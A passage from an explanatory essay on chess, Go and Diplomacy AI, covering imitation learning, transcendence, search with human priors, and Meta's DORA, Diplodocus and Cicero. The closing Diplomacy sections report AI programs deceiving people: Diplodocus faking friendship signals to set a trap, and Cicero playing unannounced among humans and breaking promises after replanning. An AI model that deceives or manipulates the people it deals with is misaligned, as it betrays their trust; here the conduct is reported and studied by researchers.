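| 1400–1599 | 62.1% | 69.8% | 87.0% |
| 1600–1799 | 77.9% | 81.9% | 88.3% |
| 1800–1999 | 89.4% | 90.7% | 91.2% |

Amplifying random features instead raised the lowest band only to 16.3%, so the gain depended on choosing relevant features. With the new output layers, the blunder rate at settings where Maia-2 had originally chosen wrongly fell from 52.5% to 8.0%.

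Jiao and colleagues trained new output layers only on the highest rating setting, then applied them to the others. Accuracy in the lowest band still reached 80.0%. The layers were not trained on low-rating states, so they could not have memorised the right answers for them. A rule for choosing moves that works on the network's internal state when it imitates an expert therefore works almost as well when it imitates a beginner.

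Jiao and colleagues used only positions that Maia-2 solves at its highest setting and gets wrong at its lowest. The original 14.4% is therefore low by design and does not measure how often Maia-2 finds the best move in ordinary games. The target moves are also the moves Maia-2 chooses at its highest setting, so the experiment could recover only what Maia-2 could already do. The experiment also did not produce a generally stronger player. When the team applied a layer trained for one concept to positions about other concepts, the modified model did worse on average than the original at every setting above the lowest band.

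Within those limits, the study shows that a model can make a beginner's mistake even when it has the information to avoid it. At a low setting, Maia-2 still detects that a piece is under attack, but it chooses a move that ignores the threat because players at that level often ignore it too. Maia-2 may have learned to detect such threats from strong players' games, since it trained on players at every level and its beginner and expert settings share nearly all their weights. The study therefore doesn't show that copying weak players is enough to acquire this knowledge. Repeating the experiment on the original Maia 1100, which learned only from players rated 1100 to 1199, would be a better test of that.

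### Why a shared mistake counts as a correct answer

The gap between what Maia-2 represents and what it plays comes from its training objective, which, as in any imitation learning, rewards matching people's moves whether or not those moves win. Suppose 100 players rated 1100 can each take a pawn, but doing so loses the queen, and 60 of them take it. If a network detects the trap and gives the capture a probability of only 0.05, training will push that probability up towards 0.6. Maia also learns to predict who will win, which may help it represent threats, but without search this prediction does not affect its move.

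Suppose 60 of 100 players would mistakenly take a pawn. A network that always plays its most probable move would take it every time. If only 10 would take it, the network never would. Maia's bots therefore make the mistakes that most players share more often than people do, and leave out the rarer ones. The two bots' ratings suggest that, at their levels, the rarer mistakes hurt people's results more.

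## When a model plays better than the people it imitates

Two of Maia's bots have higher ratings than the players they learned from, although Maia is trained only to predict moves. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) studied when a model can outperform everyone it learned to imitate, which they call *transcendence*.

### When the average beats the best player

Suppose $k$ players with policies $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_k$ contribute equally to the training data in every position. With unlimited data, a perfect imitator learns their average:

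$$\bar\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \pi_i(a \mid s)$$

Let $R(\pi)$ be the average reward from choosing moves with policy $\pi$, where the reward for a move might be its chance of winning. A learned policy $\hat\pi$ achieves transcendence if

$$R(\hat\pi) > \max_i R(\pi_i).$$

The paper's first proposition is that a model which samples its moves from $\bar\pi$ can never do this. Sampling from the average is the same as picking one of the players at random for each move, so its reward is the average of theirs, and an average cannot exceed its largest member:

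$$R(\bar\pi) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R(\pi_i) \le \max_i R(\pi_i)$$

Lowering the temperature changes this. It acts on the model's probabilities as it did on AlphaGo Zero's visit counts, so near zero the model almost always plays its most probable move. In effect, it plays the move that would win a vote among the players. The second proposition is that sampling at any temperature below some threshold beats the best player if and only if always playing the most probable move does.

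Take three players in one position. In the table, each row gives a different assumption about their mistakes.

| How each player chooses | Right when sampling from the average | Right when playing the most probable move |
|---|---|---|
| Best move 50% of the time, otherwise a mistake nobody else makes | 50% | 100% |
| Best move 40% of the time, otherwise a mistake nobody else makes | 40% | 100% |
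| Best move 40% of the time, otherwise the same mistake as the others | 40% | 0% |

In the first case, the average gives the best move a probability of 1/2 and each of the three mistakes 1/6. At a temperature of 0.5, the model would find the best move 75% of the time. In the second case, every player prefers a mistake to the best move, but the vote still picks the best move because it gets 40% and each mistake gets only 20%. When all three players make the same mistake 60% of the time and find the best move 40% of the time, the vote picks that mistake every time.

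Two further propositions cover cases where the vote is always right. In one, a single player knows the best move but plays at random some of the time. In the other, each player is perfect in one kind of position and plays at random in the rest. If one player in ten knows the best of 20 legal moves and the other nine guess, the average gives that move 14.5% and every other move 4.5%. But this depends on the errors being truly random. If the other nine played one tempting mistake 20% of the time, that mistake would get 18% of the average and win the vote.

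### Chess models trained on weak players

To test the theory, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues trained three networks on Lichess games from 2023. One used only games by players rated up to 1000, and the other two raised the limit to 1300 and 1500. The networks, called ChessFormer, are unrelated to the Chessformer that strengthened Leela. Each has 50 million parameters and processes a game as text, one character at a time. It is given neither the board position nor the rules. Each network played 100 games against each of three weakened versions of Stockfish, and lost a game if it failed five times in a row to produce a legal move.

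At a temperature of 0.001, the networks trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at about 1500. At a temperature of 1, they did not surpass the players they were trained on, as the first proposition predicts. The network trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass those players at any temperature.

A rating 500 points above the best player in the data implies a score of about 95% against that player, which is too large a gap to be explained by noise. But the ratings are indirect, because the networks never played the people they were rated above. The team rated the Stockfish versions by having them play Maia's bots on Lichess, then rated its own networks by having them play Stockfish.

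Most of the improvement came from a few positions. The team took games played by the 1000 network and compared its low-temperature moves with moves it might have played at a temperature of one. By Stockfish's estimate, the low temperature raised its chance of winning by about 2 percentage points per move on average, but by over 5 points in some positions. The share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice rose from 22.6% to 29.6%. This fits the idea that weak players often play sensibly until they make a serious blunder, and that a low temperature removes some of those blunders.

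In the theory, every player contributes a move in every position, but most chess positions after about the 15th move occur only once in the data. The network therefore can't just tally the moves played in each position, and must combine the moves different players made in similar ones. The theory doesn't predict how well a network will do that.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues suggest that the 1500 network failed because players rated up to 1500 make less varied choices, which leaves the vote less to correct. They looked at about 3,000 positions per dataset that had each occurred more than 100 times, and found that the variety of moves did fall as the rating limit rose. But these positions were nearly all from openings and endgames, and three datasets are too few to show that variety was the cause. The networks may also have reached a limit of their own, since none got far past 1500 and all had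 to reconstruct the board position from text. Maia 1500, which receives the board position directly, does play slightly above the rating band it was trained on, so averaging can apparently still help at that level, though much less than at 1000.

### Mistakes that players share

Averaging removes errors that individuals make but keeps those that most of them share. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues accept this limit and say their results are not evidence that a model can find solutions human experts cannot.

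In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model on invented facts stated by simulated experts, so they could control what each expert knew. When 100 experts each knew only 20% of the facts and had their own false beliefs about the rest, the model answered over 80% of questions correctly at a temperature of zero, but close to 20% at a temperature of one.

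Real people often hold the same false beliefs, as the paper points out, so a vote may fail. A model can still do better than each of them if people speak more often about what they know. For two experts $a$ and $b$, the condition is

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[(r_a(x) - r_b(x))\,(g_a(x) - g_b(x))\big] > 0,$$

where $r_a(x)$ is how well expert $a$ does on question $x$ and $g_a(x)$ is the share of the data on $x$ that comes from $a$. In chess, the questions might be positions from two openings. Suppose each player finds the right move 90% of the time in a favourite opening and 30% of the time in the other's, or 60% overall. If each supplies 80% of the recorded moves in their own favourite, a model that samples from the record is right $0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.3 = 78\%$ of the time. It outperforms both players without lowering the temperature, because the first proposition assumed that everyone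 contributes equally everywhere. Most players may fall for a trap in a rare opening, but if the few who know it reach that opening far more often, the record will mostly contain the right move.

Abreu and colleagues also describe a third route, in which a model combines facts from different experts to answer a question that none of them could. The chess experiments do not test for this.

### Why copies of strong players fall short

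Jacob, Wu and colleagues seem to claim the opposite in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*. They say that programs imitating experts play much worse than those experts in games that need complex planning, including chess, Go and Diplomacy. In Go, imitation alone had not taken programs past the middle of the expert range on online servers, although they had learned from top players. For Diplomacy, the paper compares its imitation policy with other programs, which gives little evidence of how it would do against the people it copied.

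The researchers accept that the weakest Maia models outplay the people they copy, because averaging removes individual mistakes. But from one Maia model to the next, the model's strength rises much less than that of the players it copies. The researchers ran no matches against people, so they used the bots' Lichess ratings to estimate that Maia 1900 is hundreds of points below its players.

The two claims are compatible if models that imitate strong players are limited by their lack of lookahead, as AlphaGo's imitation policy probably was. Adding search should then help a lot when a model imitates strong players but only a little when it imitates weak ones.

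Allie, the model that learned from 91 million Lichess games, offers a direct test. Allie's developers had several versions of it play 7,483 blitz games against 2,412 people and estimated its strength against opponents of different ratings:

| Version of Allie | Strength against players rated 1100 | Strength against players rated 2500 |
|---|---|---|
| No search, samples moves, set to the opponent's rating | 1134 | 2136 |
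| No search, plays the most probable move, always set to 2500 | 1799 | 2260 |
| Search with 50 simulations per move | 1180 | 2318 |
| Search with 50 simulations on average, more in harder positions | 1196 | 2528 |

Without search, Allie matches players rated 1100 but falls 364 points short of those rated 2500. Playing the most probable move recovers 124 of these points, so averaging helps even at this level, but not enough. The best version with search closes the gap, while search adds only about 60 points against players rated 1100, as one would expect if missing lookahead were the main problem.

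A weakness of the test is that the search relies on Allie's own moves and evaluations. When Allie is set to 1100, it predicts beginner-like moves for both sides, and this alone may keep search from adding much.

Lookahead probably explains much of the difference, and other evidence supports this. In Jacob and colleagues' tests, search improved the prediction of human moves by at most 0.2 percentage points for players rated 1100, 0.5 for those rated 1500 and 1.1 for those rated 1900. For the 1500 group, the gain was 0.2 points in three-minute games and 0.7 in ten-minute games, although the margins of error are wide enough that the two gains might not differ. Maia 1900 also comes closest to its players' level in bullet chess, where people have almost no time to calculate. Strong players also make fewer of the scattered mistakes that a vote removes, but none of these tests measures how much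 that contributes.

### Searching with networks trained on human games

Jacob and colleagues used the same search as AlphaGo and AlphaZero, with move probabilities $P$ from a network that imitates people. The constant $c$ in the selection rule sets how strongly the search favours moves that people would play. Grill and colleagues had shown in 2020 that after $N$ simulations, the share of visits to each move approximates the policy $\pi$ that maximises

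$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,Q(a) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(P, \pi), \qquad \beta \approx \frac{c}{\sqrt{N}}.$$

The first term rewards moves that lead to good positions, and the second is a KL penalty for departing from the human policy. A larger $c$ keeps the program closer to human play, while more simulations give the evaluations more weight.

Suppose people play a mistake 60% of the time and the best move 40%, and the search estimates the expected result at 0 after the mistake and 0.4 after the best move. With 49 simulations and $c = 10$, the formula gives the mistake a probability of 53%, so it remains the first choice. With $c = 2$, the probability drops to 30%. Unlike averaging, search can therefore correct a mistake that most players make, as long as the value function rates it below the best move.

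Jacob and colleagues tried several values of $c$, using Maia 1900 for chess and a network trained on 73,000 professional games for Go. All versions with search ran 50 simulations per move.

| Value of $c$ | Chess: moves matched | Chess: score against the same network without search | Go: moves matched | Go: score against the same network without search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 53.2% | – | 57.8% | – |
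| 10 | 53.6% | 72.2% | 58.1% | 73.2% |
| 5 | 54.0% | 79.5% | 58.3% | 80.5% |
| 2 | 54.3% | 88.0% | 58.5% | 87.6% |
| 1 | 53.8% | 92.2% | 58.1% | 94.6% |
| 0.5 | 52.4% | 94.4% | 57.1% | 96.4% |

Up to a point, search makes the program both stronger and better at predicting people. The lowest value of $c$ is the only one at which it plays less like them than the network alone does. This probably explains why search made Maia's predictions worse in its creators' tests, which used an ordinary engine's settings.

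Both sides in these matches sampled their moves at a temperature of one, where the network without search has no benefit from averaging. At a temperature of 0.3, search with $c = 2$ still scored 86% in chess and 85% in Go, so most of its advantage is separate from the benefit of a lower temperature.

Search needs a value function as well as a policy. Maia and Allie learned both from human games, by training to predict the winner in addition to the moves. Allie's predictions of the winner correlated with the results about as well as Stockfish's evaluations did after it examined a million positions, though Allie had the advantage of being given the players' ratings. Allie also trained on more than 500 times as many human games as the AlphaGo value network that memorised its training games.

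Allie therefore reached 2528 without self-play or help from an engine. Its outcome feedback came from games that people had already played against one another. It matched players rated 2500 but did not clearly surpass them, and its developers did not report how much a longer search would improve its play. Allie predicts how long a person would think about each position and runs a proportional number of simulations. Against players rated 2500, this made it 210 points stronger than running 50 simulations every time, with about the same total computation.

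### Adding an engine's evaluations

*Matilda* (Carlson, 2026) takes its move evaluations from a chess engine instead of human games. Maia-3 proposes its 16 most probable moves, and Stockfish scores each one. A small additional network learns to adjust Maia-3's probabilities so that they better predict what people play, without changing Maia-3 itself.

On blitz moves by players rated above 3000, the model's first choice matched the human move 66.1% of the time, compared with 60.1% for Maia-3. To measure how much Stockfish's scores contributed, Carlson trained two smaller versions on the same data, one with the scores and one without. The scores reduced prediction loss by 2.3% for players rated 2800 to 2900, 5.1% for those rated 2900 to 3000, and 9.6% for those above 3000. They helped most where Maia-3's first choice failed for tactical reasons and the player had avoided it.

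Matilda barely improved on Maia-3 for players below 2800, but Carlson gave it no Stockfish scores for blitz games at those ratings, so this does not show that search is useless there. A version for Go allows a fairer comparison because it had search results for both amateurs and professionals. The search results made almost no difference for amateurs, but reduced the loss by 1.8% for professional games from 2014 and 2015 and by 2.2% for games from 2025. The older games predate strong Go programs, so professionals memorising computer moves cannot explain the whole gain.

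Carlson concludes that the engine supplies the calculation that strong players do and a pure imitator lacks. The chess data call for some caution because bots and accounts that Lichess had flagged for breaking its rules made most of the moves by players rated above 3000. Carlson excluded them, but any undetected engine users who remained would also make Stockfish seem good at predicting human moves. The experiments measure prediction, so they do not show how strongly Matilda plays.

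### Imitating Stockfish

An engine can also replace the human teacher. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, took 10 million ordinary Lichess games and discarded the players' moves. In each of about 530 million positions, Stockfish 16 spent 50 milliseconds on every legal move and estimated the chance of winning after it, which produced 15.3 billion estimates. A transformer with 270 million parameters learned to predict these estimates. It plays by scoring every legal move and choosing the one with the highest score, without looking ahead.

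A transformer trained to copy Stockfish's judgements of Lichess positions reached a Lichess blitz rating of 2895 against people, which is grandmaster level. Allie, a slightly larger transformer trained to copy people's moves on Lichess, reached only about 2260 against strong players when it played without search. The main difference between the models is what they were trained to copy, although they differ in other ways and their ratings come from different opponents.

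The rating of 2895 probably overstates the network's strength. Against other bots on Lichess it was rated 2299, while Stockfish, at the setting that produced the training data, was rated 2713. Ruoss and colleagues suggest several reasons for the gap between the network's two ratings: people resign lost games that a bot would play on, ratings from the two groups of opponents are hard to compare, and bots punish occasional tactical errors more severely. The network also relied on Stockfish to finish some games. When it rated its top five moves above 99%, those ratings didn't distinguish a quick win from aimless play, so the team used Stockfish to confirm that the position was winning and choose among the moves.

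In a tournament between programs, the network was 412 points below its teacher. Larger networks did better, but the researchers could not tell whether size alone would close the gap. They also note that the method needs a strong teacher and is unlikely to produce a player much better than it. Averaging helps less here than it did with weak human players, because one consistent teacher supplies every label.

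In tests with a smaller network, a model trained to predict the value of every move solved 83% of chess puzzles, while one trained to copy only Stockfish's best move solved 66%. But values for every move provide about 30 times as much training data, and most of the difference disappeared when both methods had the same amount.

Networks can also learn this well from self-play. In the same tournament, Leela's policy network without search was rated 2292, almost the same as the imitator of Stockfish, and its value network was rated 2418. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) reports that a later Leela network plays at grandmaster level from its policy alone. Leela's networks also learned from a stronger player, which was the network combined with search. Stockfish 16's network, as Ruoss and colleagues describe it, learned instead from the scores of an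 earlier Stockfish, which relied on rules of thumb that people had written.

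## What happened when self-play met human players in Diplomacy

Unlike chess, Go and StarCraft II, Diplomacy has seven players, each commanding a European great power before the First World War. A player who gets no help from the others will usually lose. Meta's AI laboratory published three notable programs for the game in 2021 and 2022. DORA learned by self-play alone, Diplodocus combined self-play with human games, and Cicero also negotiated with people in English.

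### Orders that have to match

The map has 75 provinces, 34 of which contain a supply centre. Each player starts with three or four centres and one army or fleet for each, and wins by controlling 18 centres. Players write their orders in secret and reveal them simultaneously. A unit can hold its position, move to a neighbouring province, help carry an army across water, or support another unit, including a rival's.

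An attack on an occupied province normally fails without support, and a support order counts only if it matches the attacker's exact move. Two allies who want to take a province therefore have to settle who attacks and who supports. Either arrangement works, but if both support, nobody attacks, and if both attack, they block each other.

Experienced players often agree to a draw. A common scoring rule then gives player $i$, who holds $C_i$ centres, a share of

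$$\frac{C_i^2}{\sum_j C_j^2}.$$

Three survivors with 17, 10 and 7 centres would score 66%, 23% and 11%. Scores always add up to 100%, so every gain comes at someone's expense. An equal share among seven players is 14.3%.

In the full game, players negotiate in private before each turn. The *no-press* version, also called gunboat, bans conversation, so players can signal only through their orders. For example, a player might support a neighbour's unit that nobody is attacking to show goodwill.

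### How DORA learned without human games

A Diplomacy player can have up to 17 units, each with an average of 26 valid orders, so there are often more than $10^{20}$ possible combinations of orders per turn. Earlier neural-network programs learned from human games which combinations were plausible. DORA, which Bakhtin and colleagues introduced in 2021, was the first to learn the seven-player no-press game without any human data.

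Its training loop resembles AlphaZero's, but AlphaZero's tree search is designed for games in which players take turns. When players move at the same time, as in matching pennies, a predictable player is easy to exploit, so the search has to produce a probability for each action instead of a single best action.

DORA looks one turn ahead. A policy network proposes sets of orders for every player, and the program keeps the most probable ones. It then treats the turn as a small game in which each player chooses one set from a short list, and a value network scores the position that would result. To find an approximate equilibrium of this small game, DORA simulates it many times with a method called *regret matching*. An action's regret, $R(a)$, is the total amount by which it would have beaten the player's actual mixture of choices so far. In the next simulation, the player chooses action $a$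 with probability

$$\sigma(a) = \frac{\max(0, R(a))}{\sum_b \max(0, R(b))}.$$

Regrets of 3, 1 and −2 would give probabilities of 75%, 25% and 0%. In a two-player zero-sum game, the average of these choices approaches an equilibrium, but this isn't guaranteed with seven players.

The policy network learns to imitate the mixture the search finds. The value network learns to predict the average value of the positions one turn later, whereas AlphaZero's learns from the final result of the game.

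This loop can miss a good action if the policy network never proposes it. Bakhtin and colleagues give an example in which France has a strong position that only two of Austria's possible actions would upset, and a random choice would find one about once in a million tries. DORA therefore makes small changes to actions that already look good. It picks a place on the map, tries new orders for the units next to it, and adds the variant that does best against the current equilibrium. In a two-player version of the game, this raised DORA's rating from 927 to 1,023, while trying random legal orders raised it only to 956.

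### DORA against top players in a two-player version

France against Austria is a popular two-player variant of Diplomacy with the same map and almost the same rules. It keeps the enormous number of possible actions but removes the need for allies, so the minimax guarantee applies.

Bakhtin and colleagues invited several of the variant's top players to face DORA and let them play as many practice games as they liked first. In 26 official games, DORA won all 13 as Austria and averaged 73% as France, which is much harder to play. After a statistical correction for luck, its overall average was 78%.

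DORA was still far from an equilibrium. A second program, trained only to beat a frozen copy of it, won 90.5% of their games. Like KataGo, DORA could beat the best people it met but had weaknesses that a dedicated attacker could find. Still, in this variant it surpassed top players without human data.

### Why DORA failed with seven players

In the seven-player game, the researchers put one copy of a program among six copies of another. They mainly compared their agent with SearchBot, an earlier program that searches one turn ahead using networks trained on human games. They also trained a version of their agent that started from human games and then improved by self-play.

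| Program playing alone | The six other players | Score of the program playing alone |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from a second training run | 7.5% |
| DORA from a second training run | DORA | 3.2% |
| Self-play from a human start | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| SearchBot | Self-play from a human start | 0.5% |
| Self-play from a human start | DORA | 3.2% |
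| DORA | Self-play from a human start | 2.2% |

A difference in strength cannot explain the results between DORA and SearchBot. If DORA were simply weaker, one SearchBot playing against six DORAs should have scored more than an equal share of 14.3%, but it scored 1.1%. A difference in strength also cannot explain the results between two DORA runs that used the same algorithm and differed only in their random starting points, because each did badly against copies of the other.

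Bakhtin and colleagues conclude that the runs probably reached different equilibria. Each population had its own conventions, such as who attacks and who supports, and an outsider's orders didn't match them. DORA had competed in every training game and learned from the results, but it had no way to learn which conventions other players would follow.

Any outsider is at a disadvantage in this test, because six copies of one program always share their conventions. The agent that started from human games still scored 36.3% among SearchBots, probably because both had learned human conventions. DORA could also make up for some of the mismatch with better tactics. It scored 22.8% among six copies of DipNet, a program that only imitates people, although SearchBot scored 49.4% against the same opponents.

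Starting self-play from human data was not enough to keep an agent close to human conventions. The researchers got the best results from such an agent by freezing the network that proposed actions during training games and stopping training early. Even then, the agent's play changed greatly. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* reports that its first choice matched only 37.8% of the orders people gave to their units, compared with 29.1% for DORA.

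### Adding a penalty for departing from human play

The same paper introduced piKL, which extends the KL-penalised search it used for chess and Go to games in which players move at the same time. Each player $i$ tries to maximise

$$u_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_i, \tau_i),$$

where $u_i$ is the player's expected score, $\pi_i$ is the player's policy, $\pi_{-i}$ is everyone else's, and $\tau_i$ is the human imitation policy. If $Q(a)$ is the expected score from action $a$, the best policy gives it a probability proportional to

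$$\tau_i(a)\,e^{Q(a)/\lambda}.$$

Suppose people choose action A 60% of the time and action B 40%. If both are worth the same, the formula keeps the human proportions whatever the value of $\lambda$. If B is worth 5 percentage points more, its probability rises to 52% with $\lambda = 0.1$ and to 99% with $\lambda = 0.01$. The penalty keeps a program to human habits when several choices are about equally good, but lets it abandon them when following them would lose too much value. This suits conventions well, because choosing one over another matters mainly for matching what other people do.

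Jacob and colleagues first tried the penalty in search alone, with networks trained only on human games. In games among players drawn at random from a pool of eight programs, the imitation policy averaged 7.9%. Ordinary search with the same networks raised this to 31.3%, and search with a mild penalty reached 32.9%. Most of the gain therefore came from search, without further self-play training. Search with the mild penalty also matched human orders about 6% better than ordinary search.

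### Diplodocus and the best-response agent

Diplodocus, which Bakhtin and colleagues described in 2022, uses the penalty in a self-play loop much like DORA's. It also allows for different types of player by picking each player's $\lambda$ at random from 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 when it searches for a move. A player with a high $\lambda$ stays close to how humans have played, while one with a low $\lambda$ mostly maximises its expected score.

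Diplodocus normally chooses its own actions with $\lambda = 0.0001$, so the penalty barely restricts them. The human data mainly affects its predictions of what the other six players will do, and therefore which actions seem worthwhile. On the opening turn it uses a higher $\lambda$, which makes its first moves more varied and more human-like.

The researchers trained two versions. Diplodocus-High learned from games in which the players' $\lambda$ was 0.01 or 0.1, and Diplodocus-Low from games in which it was 0.0001 or 0.1. They also built BRBot, a *best-response* agent. In its training games, one player learned only to maximise its score while the other six followed the human imitation policy, which stayed fixed.

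An imitation policy makes blunders that people would usually avoid, and an agent trained against it can come to rely on those blunders. Diplodocus instead trains with a range of $\lambda$ values, so its opponents follow human habits but are less likely to make disastrous moves.

In games among a varied population of programs, the two versions of Diplodocus, which trained by self-play that stayed near human play, scored 29% and 28%. BRBot scored 18%, and DORA, which trained by self-play from scratch, scored 13%. HedgeBot, which searched with networks trained on human games and had no self-play training, scored 14%. All five had the same network architecture, and the standard error was about one percentage point. Self-play that stayed near human play thus roughly doubled HedgeBot's score, while self-play from scratch gave no advantage over it.

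### The tournament with 62 people

Bakhtin and colleagues then held a 200-game no-press tournament with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had six people and one of four programs, and each program played 50 games. The people knew that a program was present but not which player it was. The organisers paid them by the hour to discourage collusion.

| Player | Games | Average score, with standard error | Elo rank among 43 regular players |
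|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 50 | 27% ± 4% | 1 |
| Highest-rated person | 13 | 25% ± 6% | 2 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 50 | 26% ± 4% | 3 |
| BRBot | 50 | 23% ± 4% | 6 |
| DORA | 50 | 13% ± 3% | 32 |

The researchers caution that the results do not prove that Diplodocus is better than the best people, or even clearly better than BRBot. The 4-point gap between Diplodocus-High and BRBot is smaller than its standard error of about 5.7 points. Two people had higher averages than both versions of Diplodocus, though one had played two games and the other only one. The contractor running the tournament also ended many of the first 80 or so games too early.

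DORA's lower score is harder to attribute to chance, since it trailed Diplodocus-High by 14 points with a standard error of 5. Still, DORA did about as well as a typical participant, averaging 13% while the six people in its games averaged 14.5%. With the same learning method, it had beaten top players in two-player games.

BRBot outperformed most human players without self-play, by learning from the results of games against a good enough model of people. Its training opponents were fixed imitations of people, and it scored 23% while the people in its games averaged about 13%. The comparison among programs suggests that self-play that stays near human conventions improves performance further, but the tournament was too small to confirm that against people.

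Three expert players also reviewed seven games by each program without knowing which was which. All three chose a version of Diplodocus as the strongest and as the one they would most like to work with, but they disagreed about which version. One called Diplodocus-Low exceptional, and another called it very weak because it abandoned its own position for risky adventures.

The experts agreed more about DORA, which they said attacked too many neighbours at once. One noted that as Turkey it kept acting as though Russia would not attack, and that it did not account for people wanting revenge. BRBot offered support to almost everyone, sometimes at its own expense, and one expert pointed out that this made its support useless as a signal of friendship.

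### How Diplodocus surprised an expert

Diplodocus used human data but still found strategies that experienced players avoid. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped develop Cicero, describes several in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026). People usually play Germany as a land power, because fleets do little to defend it. Diplodocus built fleets and attacked Scandinavia, leaving its border with France weak. Most French players did not attack, because a Germany with so many fleets did not seem to threaten them. In another game, as England, the program gave up its whole homeland, and with it the ability to build new units, but later recaptured the homeland and finished in a very strong position.

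Diplodocus also used human signals against people. In one game, it played Italy against Zijlstra's Austria. Italy moved into one of Austria's home centres, which people often treat as an act of war, but then built fleets and repeatedly supported Austrian units that did not need it. Zijlstra took this as an offer of friendship and left himself a little exposed, and Diplodocus launched a crippling attack. A program with private conventions could not have set that trap, because Zijlstra would not have understood its signals.

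Zijlstra now fights harder for safe areas such as Scandinavia when he is under attack, and says this has helped him. He still doesn't copy the German opening in full. He suspects it would raise his average score, but he dislikes the risk of ruining a game he would otherwise do well in. Part of Diplodocus's advantage may therefore come from accepting risks that people understand but prefer to avoid. These are one player's recollections and do not show how often such plans succeeded.

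### How Cicero plans and writes messages

Human data is much harder to avoid when a game involves conversation, because nothing in self-play leads agents to use English. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) presented Cicero, which plays the full game, including private negotiation. Cicero imitates people when it writes messages and uses search and self-play to decide what to do.

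The language model that writes Cicero's messages has 2.7 billion parameters. Meta trained it first on text from the internet and then on 12.9 million messages from 40,408 human games. A model trained only to continue conversations would have imitated the negotiators in the data without any plan of its own. Meta therefore gave it an extra input, called an *intent*, which lists the orders Cicero plans to give and those it wants the recipient to give.

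The human games do not include such lists, so the researchers trained another model to infer two players' orders from their conversation, using situations in which the player was apparently telling the truth about those orders. They then labelled every message in the training data with its probable intent. For example, an intent that has France supporting England into Belgium leads the dialogue model to ask France for that support.

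A separate planning system chooses the intent. It starts with an imitation policy that predicts each player's orders from the board and the conversation, then adjusts those predictions with the same kind of KL-penalised search that Diplodocus uses. A promise therefore changes what Cicero predicts, but less so if keeping it would hurt the player who made it. In one test position, Cicero, playing France, proposed to England that they stop fighting. When England agreed, Cicero estimated an 85% chance that England would retreat and began to withdraw. When England replied with hostility, Cicero estimated about a 90% chance of an attack and kept its defences in place.

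The planner's value function comes from self-play with a penalty for departing from human play. These training games include no conversations, because simulating them would have taken too much computation. The researchers relied instead on human players' combined orders, which reflect the agreements people reach by talking.

Cicero recalculates its plan whenever it sends or receives a message. It also filters each draft message. Some filters remove nonsense or messages that contradict the plan. Another estimates how the recipient would react and rejects a message that would make Cicero's planned orders less successful, for example by revealing an attack.

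In 126 test situations, experts judged 93% of the draft messages consistent with Cicero's plan and 37% notably better than an average person's. When the language model had neither the intent nor any information about the board, the figures were 76% and 21%. The planner improved the messages, although Meta did not train the language model on whether its messages persuaded anyone. Optimisation affected what Cicero tried to achieve and which drafts it sent, but the language model learned to write them by imitation.

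### Cicero's results against people

Cicero played 40 games in an online league between August and October 2022, with five minutes for negotiation each turn. Its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its 82 opponents, and it ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game. It came second among the 19 participants who played at least five games. It also won an eight-game tournament within the league.

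The website told users that some games might include AI programs, but Meta did not tell Cicero's opponents that they were facing one. No opponent said during a game that they suspected it, though one did afterwards. Short turns may have helped Cicero go undetected, since people in a hurry also make odd mistakes.

Bakhtin and colleagues call this human-level play, and the results support that description. The results do not show that Cicero was better than the best players, or how much of its success came from negotiation rather than planning. A program that moved as well as Diplodocus might have scored highly even with mediocre messages.

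### Did Cicero win by talking?

Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, tried to separate the two. They ran 180 games in which Cicero controlled all seven powers, with three able to send messages and four silent. A third of the games used Cicero's usual messages, another third allowed only messages about game actions, and the rest replaced the messages with random ones from old human games.

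The kind of message made little difference. The best condition, allowing only messages about game actions, gained a power 0.2 more supply centres than random messages did. The 95% interval runs from −0.5 to 0.9, so the true effect may be zero. By comparison, playing as France instead of Russia gained 2.8 centres, because the starting positions are unequal.

This is good evidence that Cicero can play well without meaningful conversation, but weaker evidence about whether conversation matters in games with people. Seven copies of Cicero share the same planner and expectations, so they can often coordinate without speaking, as six DORAs could. People do not share that planner, so a message may be the only way to arrange a joint attack with them. A more direct test would compare Cicero with a silent version of itself in games against people.

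Wongkamjan and colleagues also ran about two dozen games between Cicero and people, totaling more than 200 hours of human play. Cicero won nearly all of them, even against top players. But the participants, unlike those in the 2022 league, could reliably tell which player was Cicero. They had reason to look, because the researchers asked them to mark anyone they thought was a program.

The researchers measured persuasion by comparing the orders each player planned before negotiating with the orders the player finally gave. If Germany had planned to move to the North Sea but moved to Sweden after England suggested it, they counted that as England persuading Germany. The researchers found Cicero less persuasive than people and described its communication as transactional, with little of the alliance-building typical of top players.

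This fits a limitation Cicero's developers had already acknowledged. Its planner accounts for how a message affects orders in the current turn, but not how it might affect a relationship over the rest of the game. Cicero could therefore play Diplomacy better than most people while negotiating worse than they do. Tests so far suggest that its strength came mainly from its plans, though they do not show that its messages were useless.

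### Was Cicero honest?

Bakhtin and colleagues say they controlled Cicero's dialogue so that it would be "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". The Washington Post, as quoted by Wongkamjan and colleagues, called Cicero "adept at negotiation and trickery". Part of the disagreement is about what counts as deception.

Cicero's mechanism for honesty covers only its current plan. It writes each message from the orders it intends to give at that moment, and a filter removes many drafts that contradict them. But it recalculates its plan after later messages, so it can make a promise that matches its plan and then break it. In a test on about 1,000 messages, the filter for contradictions caught only 65% of the cases it was supposed to catch.

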